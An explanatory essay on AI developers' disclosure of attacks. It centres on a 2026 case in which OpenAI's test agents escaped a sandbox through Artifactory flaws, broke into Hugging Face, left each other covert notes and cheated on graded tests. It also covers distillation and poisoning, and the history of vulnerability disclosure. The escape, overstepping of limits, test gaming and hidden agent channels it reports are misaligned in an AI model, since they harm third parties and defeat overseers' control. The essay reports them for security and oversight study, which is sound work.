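# How Much AI Developers Should Disclose About Attacks on Their Own Systems

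## Who attacks AI developers, and what a disclosure contains

AI developers are the companies that train and run large AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Like other companies with valuable data, they suffer break-ins. A developer that finds an intruder in its systems must decide what to say, whom to tell and when, usually starting before it knows how the intruders got in or what they took. Disclosure means sharing information about a break-in outside the company, whether in a public post or a confidential report to a regulator.

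Companies have handled disclosure very differently. SolarWinds, a software maker whose updates intruders had secretly altered, published an advisory in December 2020, one day after the security firm FireEye told it of the breach. TechTarget's *Transparency after a cyber attack* reports that Ronald Plesco, a lawyer on the case, had never before had a client ask to go public without knowing the results of the investigation. In 2023, an intruder got into an online forum where OpenAI's staff discussed the company's technologies. OpenAI told its staff and board but not the public, and the breach became public only when the New York Times reported it the following year, according to ITPro's *Hackers stole OpenAI product secrets in 2023 data breach*.

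### What counts as an attack on a developer

Many attacks on AI developers would be familiar to any software company. In May 2026, malicious code in a common open-source library reached the computers of two OpenAI employees. From there, the attackers copied a limited number of credentials (passwords, keys and certificates that prove identity) from the company's internal code repositories. OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026) reports no sign that they took customer data or altered any software.

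Other targets are particular to AI. Model weights are the numbers, produced by training, that make up the finished model, so a thief who copies them has the model. Attackers can also target training data. In a poisoning attack, someone alters the examples or labels a model learns from so that it performs worse or picks up behaviour the attacker wants.

An attacker can also copy much of what a model does without entering the developer's network. In this method, called distillation, the attacker sends the model a large number of questions through its public interface and trains another model on the answers. Developers use distillation legitimately to make smaller versions of their own models. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes campaigns by three Chinese AI companies that held over 16 million exchanges with its model Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent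 accounts. By October 2026, Anthropic had early evidence that new defences had cut the data harvested by around 90 to 99%, according to its *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026).

Sources disagree about whether this kind of copying is a security breach. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) treats it as theft of intellectual property that does not typically threaten the confidentiality, integrity or availability of an AI service, the three properties by which security engineers usually define a breach. Bieringer, Mc Gregor and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, a paper on how AI security reporting should work, class all model stealing as an attack on confidentiality. They add that practitioners tend not to distinguish the theft of a model file from copying by repeated questions, because the damage looks the same, and that this can hide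 the cause and the remedy. The difference also affects what a developer can disclose. A developer can report how a thief got in to steal a file, but a distillation campaign may involve no break-in. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes a case in which the operators extracted normally hidden reasoning by manipulating their exchanges with the models, without breaking encryption or compromising a database. In such a case, the developer can disclose mostly the accounts involved and the volume and patterns of their questions.

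Finally, the intruder may be an AI agent, a model that software allows to act over many steps, for example by running commands or browsing the web. An outsider may have sent it, or it may be the developer's own. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that in July 2026 the company's agents escaped internal security tests and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and datasets, and into part of OpenAI's own research infrastructure. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents were able to read 956 stored secrets on OpenAI's systems, and that Anthropic and Meta have since said their models also hacked real systems during testing. A developer whose own agent is the intruder also holds the attacker's records. It can read what the agent did and often the reasoning it wrote down while doing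 it, whereas most victims have only the traces left on their own machines.

Misuse of a model against other people is a separate matter. Google Threat Intelligence Group found that an Iranian government-backed group had used Google's Gemini model to look up official email addresses and invent pretexts for approaching its targets. The group did not break into Google to do this, and its victims were elsewhere. But attacks and misuse can lead to one another. *AI-Linked Breaches Mount as WorkOS, Northflank, Trigger.dev Disclose Hacks* (Arghire, 2026) reports that hackers have been harvesting the access tokens that customers' programs use to log in to AI services. Stealing a token is an attack on its holder, and anything harmful the thief then does with the model is misuse.

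### Vulnerabilities and incidents

A disclosure can concern a vulnerability or an incident. A vulnerability is a flaw in a system that an attacker can use. An incident is an event in which someone or something attacked or compromised a system. Some formal definitions, such as the one Bieringer and colleagues adopt, also include events that only potentially endanger a system.

A vulnerability disclosure identifies a flaw in a program, the versions affected and how to repair them, even though the flaw may never have been used in an attack. Because the flaw affects everyone who runs the program, researchers commonly practise coordinated disclosure, which means telling the maker privately first and publishing after a fix or a deadline. An incident disclosure describes what happened to a particular organisation on particular dates, and it is most urgent for the people whose data or accounts the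 intruder reached. An incident need not involve a software flaw, since the intruder may have tricked an employee into giving up a password.

One event often calls for both an incident report and a vulnerability report. When OpenAI's agents exploited a flaw in the software the company used to manage code packages, OpenAI had its own incident to deal with and a vulnerability to report to the software's maker, JFrog. The two duties can conflict if the flaw is a zero-day, one for which the maker has no fix when an attacker first uses it. A full account of the incident would then reveal the flaw to every reader before a fix exists.

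The distinction works somewhat differently for AI models. Most ordinary software flaws are specific bugs that a programmer can correct, but the known weaknesses of models, such as their openness to poisoned data, are general. Bieringer and colleagues argue that virtually all models share these weaknesses, so there is little to learn from another report that they exist. They see more value in learning which weaknesses attackers actually exploit, and that information comes from incidents. They also point out that a developer may be unable to fix such a weakness, which leaves it unclear how a rule of "publish after the fix" should apply.

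### The layers of detail

Disclosures can vary in how much detail they give. Suppose an invented developer, Alder AI, downloads a public dataset of recipes for training. An attacker has doctored one of the files so that the Alder server that processes it starts running the attacker's commands. The attacker collects the passwords stored on that server, uses them to open a customer-support database, and copies 12,000 conversations. Alder could publish any of the following.

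| Layer | What it contains | What Alder AI would publish |
|---|---|---|
| Bare fact | That an attack happened, and roughly when | "In early March an outsider gained access to part of our network." |
| Impact | What the attacker reached, took or changed, and what affected people should do | The intruder copied 12,000 support conversations but no model weights. Customers should change any password they mentioned in one. |
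| Indicators of compromise | Traces by which others can spot the same intruder | The network addresses the intruder used, and the digital fingerprint of the doctored file |
| Attack techniques | The intruder's methods, described in words | The intruder came in through a training dataset, gathered stored passwords and moved on to the support database. |
| Vulnerability details | Which software has the flaw, and what the flaw is | The name and version of the program that processed the dataset, and what it gets wrong |
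| Working exploit | A method or program that takes advantage of the flaw | The doctored file itself, or code that produces one |

The layers serve different readers. A customer mostly needs to know the impact. An indicator helps another company search its own records for the same intruder, but stops being useful once the intruder changes addresses or files. A description of techniques also helps against other intruders who work in the same way. Researchers use a proof of concept, an exploit written as a demonstration, to check whether a system is vulnerable and whether a repair has worked.

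Notices vary widely in depth. Trigger.dev, a company that runs background tasks for other firms' software, disclosed an attack on 1 November 2026 in a few sentences. Allam (2026) wrote in *Security Disclosure* that an attacker had gained access to some customers' environment variables (program settings that often contain passwords), and that the company had blocked the exploit and emailed the affected account owners with steps to take. The notice does not describe the exploit.

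WorkOS, which supplies login software, gave more detail, over two notices. Its *October 30th, 2026 Data Security Incident* (2026), published on 2 November, listed the kinds of business data exposed and mentioned an AI-assisted attack framework, but didn't explain how the intruder had got in. Four days later, the *Update for October 30th, 2026 Data Security Incident* (2026) described four gaps in the company's protections, including a weak password that WorkOS had never meant for live use. It also identified the intruder as an AI agent that had escaped from a security researcher's test environment. The researcher had contacted WorkOS after the first notice appeared, and outside forensic specialists checked the claim against the company's logs.

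### Details peculiar to AI

Agent tooling, the software around a model that lets it act, is one of three kinds of detail that rarely appear in disclosures about ordinary software. It includes the harness (the program that carries out the model's requests and returns the results), the tools the model can call, the sandboxes, or isolated computers, where its commands run, and the channels through which it receives orders. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company's first notice about the July intrusion, mentioned a framework that appeared to build on a security research harness and that ran thousands of actions across short-lived sandboxes. If the attacked system is itself an agent, tooling details cover which of its tools or barriers failed.

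Another is the data vector, the data through which an attack enters. This might be a malicious dataset like the one in Alder's case, a set of poisoned training examples, or a document with hidden instructions that a model reads and follows. The file that would let another developer test its defences can also be the file an imitator would want. Developers often keep their data and models confidential as well, which makes it hard to show outsiders what happened. Bieringer and colleagues suggest identifying the underlying cause and demonstrating it on a separate, public model, though they concede that finding the cause may be hard or impossible.

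Model identity means which model and version was used in the attack or targeted by it, and which safeguards it had. Hugging Face could not name the attacker's model in its first notice because the company did not yet know which one was used. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) gives the versions of the copied models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. Bieringer and colleagues recommend disclosing the exact version so that companies that build products on models trained by others can check whether a problem affects them.

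A developer can describe each of these in more or less detail. For example, Alder could say that "an AI agent" took part in the attack, name the model, or publish the agent's complete logs.

### Recipients, claimed benefits and feared costs

A developer can disclose an attack to the people whose data the intruder reached, the makers of any flawed software, other AI developers and cloud providers, security firms, regulators, police and intelligence agencies, and the public. It can also give these recipients different details at different times, which is called staged disclosure. In the distillation case, Anthropic publicly named the three companies and gave the scale of each campaign, and said it was sharing technical indicators with other AI developers, cloud providers and the authorities.

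People who favour disclosure claim several benefits for it:

- Warning. Others can look for the same attack. Craig Williams of Cisco Talos, a threat-research group, told TechTarget that far fewer attacks would succeed if every company knew what the attackers' software looked like. After Hugging Face published its timeline, the security company Elastic matched each stage of the intrusion to detection rules that its customers could switch on.
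- Fixing. A software maker can repair a flaw once it knows of it, and users can protect themselves. After the May 2026 theft, OpenAI asked people with its Mac applications to update them by 12 June, because it was replacing the certificates that prove the applications are genuine.
- Accountability. Outsiders can judge whether the developer took proper care and whether its account holds up. Fortune (2026) reported in July that security researchers and executives were pressing OpenAI to share more about what its agents had done and to make sure that proper guardrails were in place.
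- Learning. Testers cannot try every malicious input that a model might receive, since the number is practically endless. Bieringer and colleagues expect incident reports to narrow the search by showing what attackers do in practice.

The first feared harm is attacker learning, in which a disclosure teaches present or future attackers something they would not otherwise have known, or known as soon. Omar Santos, an engineer at Cisco, told TechTarget that attackers will weaponise a published proof of concept "in two seconds", although he thinks sophisticated attackers can work out the same information from the software patch alone.

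Disclosing an attack while the intruder is still in the system can also interfere with the response. Nathan Einwechter of the security firm Vectra warned in the same article that an intruder who learns of the discovery may set up a second way in and go quiet, or start destroying things. He therefore advises responders not to upload unusual malicious files to public analysis sites, which attackers often watch for signs that a victim has noticed them.

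Companies also fear liability. Anything they write down about an attack may later be used as evidence against them. Many organisations limit both their internal records and their public statements for this reason, and to protect their reputation. Finally, companies fear revealing secrets. Ryan Olson of Unit 42, another threat-research group, remarked that a small piece of shared data can reveal a lot without the sender realising it. AI developers have particular reason to worry, because a thorough account of an attack may describe the models, training data and internal tools that they keep from competitors.

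## What was disclosed after the July 2026 Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, OpenAI was using a set of test problems called ExploitGym to measure how well some of its models could find and exploit software flaws. It ran the models as agents, without some of their usual safeguards, in an environment that was supposed to keep them off the internet. The agents got out anyway, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into the servers behind Hugging Face's platform. Hugging Face removed them on 13 July without knowing who was running them.

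Details of the episode came out over seven weeks, from a private report on 6 July to two long public reports on 26 August.

### A private report to JFrog

OpenAI made the first disclosure before the Hugging Face break-in began. On 6 July, it told JFrog about a vulnerability in Artifactory, a JFrog program that stores software packages and supplies them to other machines. OpenAI ran its own copy so agents could install software without a direct internet connection. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, published in August, agents overloaded this copy on 4 July, and staff investigating the overload found that someone or something had taken administrator-level control of it. OpenAI took the copy offline, reported the flaw and resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July.

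This was ordinary coordinated disclosure, and OpenAI made no public announcement. In *Fast Remediation Is the New Trust Model* (2026), JFrog praised the cooperation and said OpenAI was running a fully patched system less than two days after the first security event. But the repair did not contain the agents, which from 8 July used a separate, previously unknown vulnerability in Artifactory to reach the internet, and from there Hugging Face.

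### Hugging Face's notice and the matching credentials

Hugging Face published its first notice on 16 July and said it had also reported the intrusion to law enforcement. It said the intruder had come in through a malicious dataset, collected credentials and moved through several internal systems over a weekend. The company had found no tampering with public models or datasets, but was still checking whether the intruder had reached partner or customer data. It advised users to replace their access tokens and review recent activity on their accounts.

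The notice contained no exact dates and no network addresses or other indicators that outsiders could search for. Hugging Face also did not name the commercial AI models that had refused to help analyse the attack. It did not know which model the attacker had used, and guessed that it was either a commercial model whose safeguards someone had defeated or a freely downloadable one without restrictions. It did not mention the possibility that a developer had lost control of its own agents during a test.

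The next day, 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether the intruder had affected any of OpenAI's data.

On 19 July, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity in its research network. Staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym test but did not yet see a connection with Hugging Face. The next day, they found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in an account on another company's service. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face again, this time to have the credentials replaced. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them while dealing with an intruder in its systems.

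OpenAI said the matching credentials meant that the two companies might be investigating the same incident. This became more likely because Hugging Face's investigation had also found the hostname (the network name) of OpenAI's Artifactory server and the storage account where OpenAI had found the files.

Hugging Face had records of more than 17,000 of the intruder's actions but did not know who was behind them, and OpenAI did not know what its agents had done at Hugging Face. A few details were enough to settle what neither company had worked out alone. The same day, OpenAI blocked all runs of ExploitGym and cut its research environment's outside connections. All of this happened in private, and neither company had to publish anything that would help an attacker.

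### OpenAI's admission and the demands for detail

On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) announced that a combination of its models had carried out the intrusion during an internal test. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers could already use, and a more capable unreleased model. OpenAI explained that the models had been trying to obtain solutions to the test problems and had reached the internet through a zero-day vulnerability in another company's software. It did not name the software, whose maker was still working on a fix. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* describes Hugging Face's notice as the victim's view and OpenAI's post as the part the victim could not supply.

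The post did not give the date of the attack or explain why OpenAI's controls had failed to stop it. It said OpenAI's security team had discovered the activity "internally". That is consistent with the alert of 19 July, but the post did not mention that the alert came almost a week after Hugging Face had driven the agents out, or that OpenAI had needed Hugging Face's help to connect the two events. According to Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026), Reuters soon reported, citing people familiar with the investigation, that OpenAI had not noticed the hack while it was happening.

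Earlier that week, OpenAI had published a separate post about the same unreleased model, which had escaped from test environments on other occasions without breaking into any other company. Fortune (2026) pointed out that OpenAI did not say when those escapes happened, so outsiders could not tell whether they had come early enough to serve as a warning.

By 24 July, several prominent people in the field were asking OpenAI for more details. Forlini (2026), in *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details*, quoted Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who directs Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Toner wanted "far more details" so that others could learn from the case, and more openness across the industry about how companies use their AI internally. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who has since left, called for a detailed transcript. He asked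 whether the lead agent had known about the hacking or the agents under it had drifted from its aims, and how it had rationalised what it did. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, posted 13 points to explore, including whether the two models had colluded.

Many of these questions concern how the models behaved and how OpenAI supervised them. An attacker would gain little from most of the answers. A full transcript is a harder case because it would record the commands that worked along with the agents' reasoning.

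OpenAI replied that its review was unfinished. A spokesperson said outside advisers were taking part, the company's Safety and Security Committee was overseeing the work, and a technical report would follow, but gave no date for it. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had told reporters the day before that the company was still trying to understand everything that had happened.

A full explanation in July would probably have got the motive wrong. At that time, OpenAI believed that the agents had broken into Hugging Face for the test solutions. By late August, it had found that most of the agents already had correct answers, which they had obtained by cheating. In many cases they carried on because they wrongly thought the grading program would also check how they had got their answers. However, OpenAI did not need a long review to give the date of its first alert or to explain how it had learned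 of its own involvement. It knew both by 20 July, but the public did not learn them until August.

### The technical accounts of late July

Hugging Face published the first detailed account, a 23-page technical timeline dated 27 July that covered about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) reproduces the summary, in which Hugging Face explained that it had recovered some of the agents' logs from an outside server they had used as a base. Hugging Face also determined that the customer data the agents had reached consisted of five datasets that appeared to be connected with ExploitGym and a related test called CyberGym, and some operational records of searches.

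According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, the timeline gave times to the minute, quoted commands word for word and identified both routes the intruder used to get in. Hugging Face published these details after announcing on 16 July that it had closed those routes. It also admitted that several of its security tools had picked up signs of the attack but its systems had not connected them while the attack was under way, and that a wrongly configured shared account had given access to several internal systems at once.

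Some details were left out. In the commands quoted in Willison's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), placeholders replace the attack code and a network address. Pixel Envy's *Hugging Face Publishes a Technical Writeup of the OpenAI Autonomous Exploit* quotes another line with part of a web address removed. Readers could follow the attack but could not simply copy and run it. Willison still thought the document doubled as a crash course in modern attack methods.

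The detail also helped outsiders judge what the agents had been trying to do. Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee who worked on the timeline, pointed out that whenever an agent sent a destructive command to the company's cloud systems, it used a setting that only simulates the result. This was some evidence from the victim for OpenAI's earlier statement that the models were pursuing a test score and meant no harm.

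noze had listed five open questions after OpenAI's admission and judged that the timeline closed "two and a half" of them. The two were the fate of customer data and the course of the attack. OpenAI's explanation of the motive counted as half closed, since the timeline was consistent with it but came from one of the parties involved. No independent investigator had yet confirmed the findings, and the unreleased model still had no public name.

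Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, reports that the cloud company Modal Labs had acknowledged that an OpenAI agent had been on its systems. On 29 July, Hugging Face amended its account to clarify that nobody had compromised Modal's own infrastructure. The agent had taken over a program that one of Modal's customers had left open to the internet. A disclosure that mentions a third party can easily make a bystander look like another victim or the company at fault.

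Late on 27 July, JFrog publicly announced that it had released a fix for the Artifactory flaws, that its cloud customers were already protected, and that it had told customers who run their own copies to upgrade. On 28 July, OpenAI added seven points to its original post and named Artifactory as the program its models had exploited. It also described the unreleased model as an internal prototype that it had since deactivated and encrypted. OpenAI said that the agents had used exposed credentials to get into four accounts on four other services during the incident. It did not name the services but promised to notify their owners directly.

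JFrog and OpenAI withheld some technical details even after a fix was available. it-daily's *Before the Hugging Face Breach* noted that JFrog had not said how many vulnerabilities the models had used, which version of Artifactory OpenAI had been running, or what access an attacker would first need. New entries in the public vulnerability catalogue listed the affected and repaired versions, and several credited OpenAI researchers, but neither company would confirm that these were the flaws from the test. Customers therefore knew enough to upgrade but could not work out how exposed they had been.

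### The Black Hat talk and the August reports

On 5 August, two OpenAI staff members gave a late-added talk at Black Hat, a large security conference, that traced the story back to May. Since then, agents in separate test and training runs, which were not supposed to communicate, had been leaving one another notes in Artifactory, using it as an improvised message board. noze's *OpenAI and Hugging Face at Black Hat 2026* points out that neither company's earlier technical document had mentioned this channel.

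The speakers also described the agents' attacks on OpenAI's own network and the credentials that linked the two investigations. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) uses the video to assemble a chronology that starts with a training run on 7 May. To outsiders, the intrusion had looked like a break-in lasting a few days, by agents that had escaped one test. They could now see two months of related behaviour, some of it during training.

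On 26 August, OpenAI published a 37-page report and outside investigators published a separate one. OpenAI's report described an alert on 27 June that had not led it to stop the tests, and its contact with Hugging Face as a customer on 17 July. It also gave a fuller account of the damage, saying that the agents had run their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Axios reported that OpenAI also found its training may have reinforced some of the behaviour, since models had at times earned rewards after exploiting flaws in their environments.

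Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, reported that OpenAI had not published the prompt it gave the agents and that its report contained no code, making it much less technical than Hugging Face's. The report also omitted the examples of agents' messages that OpenAI staff had shown at Black Hat, although OpenAI quoted several in a shorter post the same day. One affected service appears only as "Organization 1".

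By this time, according to Securonix's *Episode II*, the news about OpenAI and Hugging Face had prompted Anthropic to review more than 141,000 test sessions, and it found intrusions by its own models. Two of the affected organisations reportedly learned of the intrusions from Anthropic. To begin this review, Anthropic only needed to know that agents in a test could break into real companies without their developer noticing, and it could do without the code or the names of the flaws.

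### Whether the companies could have made the connection sooner

OpenAI and Hugging Face compared their findings on 20 July and realized in less than a day that they had the same problem. They had already been in contact on 17 July, and a comparison then might have saved three days. This is uncertain because OpenAI had not yet noticed anything wrong on its side, and its account does not establish when Hugging Face first came across the Artifactory hostname.

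Hugging Face also had good reason not to publish a hostname like that. A company whose server appears in the records of an attack may be another victim, and Hugging Face could have accused it unfairly by identifying it in a public notice. Asking the owner privately carries much less risk.

An earlier match would have come too late to protect Hugging Face, which had already removed the agents, but it could have helped OpenAI. From 13 July, the agents turned back to OpenAI's own systems, and on 19 July they gained full administrator access to one of its research clusters, a group of linked machines. If OpenAI had known on 17 July that its tests were behind the attack, it could have stopped them two days before the agents gained that access.

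The warning signs of May and June offered a better chance. OpenAI's technical report describes several:

- In late May, an internal team saw an agent using the message board, and saw agents reaching the internet when they were not allowed to.
- On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert about suspicious activity in the research network. Staff traced it to an ExploitGym test whose agents were using Artifactory as a message board and a way to move around the network. The on-call team advised that there was no need to stop the test.
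- On 5 July, staff investigating the Artifactory outage found the signs of administrator-level control. The leaders responsible for the response did not know that the message board existed or grasp why agents communicating in this way mattered.

OpenAI has conceded that some of these signals "could have triggered an earlier response". The late May observations had not reached the people who needed them in July, so the first failure was in sharing information inside the company. There may have been other failures. *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026) quotes a New York Times report that two employees had emailed top executives months earlier to say that OpenAI was not monitoring its newest models properly during tests. According to the Times, which saw messages and spoke to the workers without naming them, executives replied that the tests had to go ahead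 as quickly as possible so the models could be released on time.

OpenAI might have been able to warn Hugging Face about an earlier incident. On 26 May, agents in an unrelated run found six exposed Hugging Face user tokens and used them to create a repository on the platform. An agent then set up a small program there to relay web traffic. OpenAI has no evidence that this activity was connected with the July intrusion, and may have discovered it only in its later investigation. If OpenAI had known and told Hugging Face at the time, Hugging Face could have cancelled the tokens and would have known to consider OpenAI as a possible source when another swarm of agents appeared in July, though the flaws in its data pipeline would have remained.

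Earlier disclosure would therefore probably have been more useful for identifying the intruder than for keeping it out. If OpenAI had stopped the tests on 27 June, or had not restarted them on 7 July, that would have helped Hugging Face more than any notice.

The way OpenAI classified the problem may also have narrowed what it shared. OpenAI says in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, a page it has updated since the summer, that it first understood the intrusion primarily as a security issue and later as a case of misalignment, in which models pursue a task in ways their developer did not intend. If staff thought of the Artifactory compromise in the same way in early July, telling JFrog about a flaw in its software would have seemed a more obvious response than warning other companies about what the agents were doing.

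### The investigation by METR and Redwood Research

On 29 July, OpenAI announced that Redwood Research and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, would examine how the agents had behaved. The investigators were Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood, who had published his list of questions days before. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) sets out the terms of the investigation.

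They worked at OpenAI's offices for six days in total. The original plan was two days at the end of July, but OpenAI invited them back twice in August after they pointed out gaps in the data. OpenAI set the scope as 26 June to 13 July, and nearly everything they reviewed came from the last week of that period. The investigation therefore did not cover the events of May or the attacks on OpenAI's own network after 13 July.

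The two sides agreed on seven questions: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, whether they worked together, and whether the nature of the test had contributed. OpenAI had asked for the last one. The agreement did not cover how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, how much security damage was done, or how good the company's own investigation and planned repairs were. It also left out three questions from METR's earlier proposal for such investigations: whether the behaviour belonged to a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour.

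Within those limits, OpenAI gave the investigators considerable access. It provided about 1.2 million entries from the message board and about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' unedited reasoning, and nine of its researchers answered questions at length. The investigators could ask for more data, but they could not search OpenAI's systems themselves or question the internal model that had driven most of the attack.

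There was far too much material for three people to read, so they relied heavily on AI agents to analyse it. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation. Wijk and colleagues warn that the agents made errors, tended to adopt the point of view of the agent whose transcript they were reading, and might have misled the investigators without the investigators noticing.

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report except a general description of the scope and terms. Citing intellectual property, it limited direct quotations of the agents' reasoning to thirty, down from more than a hundred in the private version. The investigators paraphrased some of the rest. As a check on OpenAI's power to redact, they stated at the top of the report that OpenAI had redacted nothing else important to their conclusions, except where noted. They took no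 payment, but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

One online commenter called the terms extremely restrictive and accused OpenAI of still taking full credit for an independent investigation. The commenter wanted a neutral body with the kind of access and editorial independence that the US National Transportation Safety Board has when it investigates accidents, and argued that if companies would not agree to that, legislators should consider imposing it for sufficiently severe incidents.

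The investigators thought the exercise set "an excellent precedent". They valued being there early, while OpenAI was still working out what had happened, and receiving so many unredacted transcripts. Wijk and colleagues also say they knew a harsh experience might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in again. This affected their judgement calls in drafting, editing and agreeing redactions, they say, but they stand by their substantive conclusions.

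Both assessments have some merit. Few outsiders ever see a developer's raw records of its own agents misbehaving, and the two return visits suggest that OpenAI took complaints about the data seriously. But an investigation that a company can narrow, edit and decline to repeat depends on that company's goodwill. The scope also let the investigators look into some of the July questions, such as Schulman's about how the agents justified what they did and Greenblatt's about whether the models had colluded, but not whether OpenAI should have stopped the tests in June. The public has two sources on that question: OpenAI's own report, which the investigators neither saw in advance nor checked, and what employees have told the press.

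## What the software vulnerability debate established

Most security researchers would now consider OpenAI's private report to JFrog good practice, but researchers argued bitterly for years about whether to publish flaws at all. Economists and computer scientists have since measured some of what happens after publication. Almost all of this work concerns vulnerabilities rather than incidents, but it is useful for both because a description of an attack can contain the same technical details as a report of a flaw.

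### Secrecy, full disclosure and coordinated disclosure

The case against secrecy goes back at least to 1883, when Auguste Kerckhoffs, who wrote about military codes, argued that a good system should stay secure even if the enemy knows how it works. *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (Hall, Mundahl and Park, 2025) accepts that hiding a system's design can make an attacker's work harder. It objects to depending on secrecy, because someone may discover the design anyway and the owner may have neglected other protections in the meantime.

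In the early years of computer networks, people who found a flaw usually told only the vendor, the company that made the software. From 1988, they could also tell CERT, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that checked reports, alerted vendors and published the details once a fix was available. In *Bug secrecy vs. full disclosure*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2001) writes that vendors had no reason to hurry because CERT would not publish without a fix, that many flaws stayed open for years, and that some vendors threatened researchers who wanted to speak publicly. A former CERT staff member recalled on the Secure Coding mailing list that between 1989 and 1993 vendors also threatened more than once to sue the centre if it published information about flaws in their products.

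Full disclosure grew out of this frustration. Researchers began to post flaws on public mailing lists such as Bugtraq, sometimes with a working exploit. Schneier argued that the technical details were necessary because vendors would deny a vague report and dismiss a more precise one as "theoretical" if it came without code. Demonstration code also let other people check whether a vendor's patch (the update that repairs a flaw) worked. Schneier cited a case from 2001 in which the researcher Niels Ferguson found a weakness in Intel's system for encrypting digital video but withheld the details for fear of prosecution under US copyright law. Intel maintained that the system was still secure, and customers had no way to tell who was right.

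The best-known criticism of full disclosure came from Microsoft the same year. In *It's Time to End Information Anarchy*, Scott Culp (2001), who managed the company's security response centre, pointed out that five recent worms (malicious programs that spread between computers by themselves) had all exploited flaws for which somebody had already published step-by-step instructions. Some used the same file names and code as the published examples. Culp argued that administrators did not need such instructions to protect their networks, just as nobody needs to know how to cause a headache before taking an aspirin.

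Culp wanted researchers to inform the vendor, wait for the patch, and then publish which products had the flaw, what damage an attacker could do with it, and how users could protect themselves. His dispute with Schneier was therefore mostly about whether to publish technical details and working exploits.

The worms are good evidence that attackers copy what researchers publish, but weaker evidence for waiting until a patch exists. Patches for these flaws were already available, in some cases for as much as a year, but few people had installed them. Culp took this as a sign that publishing exploits does not frighten users into protecting themselves. It also means that a rule of publishing only after a patch exists would not have stopped the worms if the researchers had published the same instructions the day after each patch came out.

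Schneier replied to Culp with an idea he called the window of exposure. It treats the danger from a flaw as a curve over time, with the area under the curve as the total danger. The danger is low while nobody knows about the flaw and grows as word spreads. It rises steeply when someone writes a tool that unskilled people can use, and falls after a patch appears, though never to zero because many users don't install it. Supporters of secrecy try to keep the curve low, while supporters of full disclosure try to shorten it by forcing the vendor to act. Schneier thought secrecy usually failed because attackers often found flaws themselves, sometimes months or years before the vendor did.

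But he thought publication should have limits. He wanted researchers to give vendors a few weeks' notice before publishing, and he agreed with Culp that handing out easy-to-use attack tools was irresponsible. He also opposed publishing flaws in critical systems that were hard to repair, such as air traffic control.

Marcus Ranum, who had built one of the first commercial firewalls, argued in *The Vulnerability Disclosure Game* (2007) that more than a decade of disclosure had achieved almost nothing. He wrote that people seemed to be finding flaws at about the same rate as ever, and that if publication made vendors write better software, the improvement would have shown by then. In his view, security companies announced flaws to get free publicity, and the practice had created a grey market in which researchers sold new attacks to the highest bidder. He granted that Microsoft, Oracle and others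 had spent huge amounts on security. However, his claim about the rate was an impression, and a steady rate could also mean that more people were looking for flaws.

Schneier took the other side in a companion essay, calling full disclosure "a damned good idea". His main argument was that a flaw mostly hurts the software's users, so the vendor has little financial reason to repair it without bad publicity. He also approved of coordinated disclosure, then usually called "responsible disclosure", but only because researchers could still publish everything if a vendor did nothing. The Shostack + Friends Blog's *"Faux" Disclosure* (2006) had criticised him the year before for overlooking this, arguing that the threat of publication is what makes vendors act.

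Coordinated disclosure was thus a compromise that gave vendors time to prepare a fix and preserved researchers' right to publish. Hall and colleagues describe it as widely accepted best practice today.

### How deadlines came to settle most disputes

Coordinated disclosure does not settle how long a vendor should get to repair a flaw. A researcher who waits as long as the vendor asks has returned to the old CERT system. In 2001, CERT was giving vendors 45 days, and Microsoft was proposing a secrecy period of 30 days. Vendors often took much longer. The Zero Day Initiative, run by the security company TippingPoint, paid outside researchers for flaws and passed them on to vendors. In August 2006 it published its list of unrepaired flaws. *The Vulnerability Protection Racket*, from CERIAS, a research centre at Purdue University, calculated that the 61 flaws on the list had been waiting an average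 of 122 days. All but five were high severity, and some had waited more than nine months.

With a fixed deadline, the researcher and the vendor don't need to agree on how dangerous a flaw is or whether the vendor is working hard enough, because both know from the start when the details will come out. The threat to publish is also more believable if the researcher treats every vendor the same way. In a 2004 mathematical analysis of the economics of disclosure, Ashish Arora, Rahul Telang and Hao Xu concluded that neither permanent secrecy nor instant publication was best for society, and that a suitably short deadline could push vendors to deliver patches in time.

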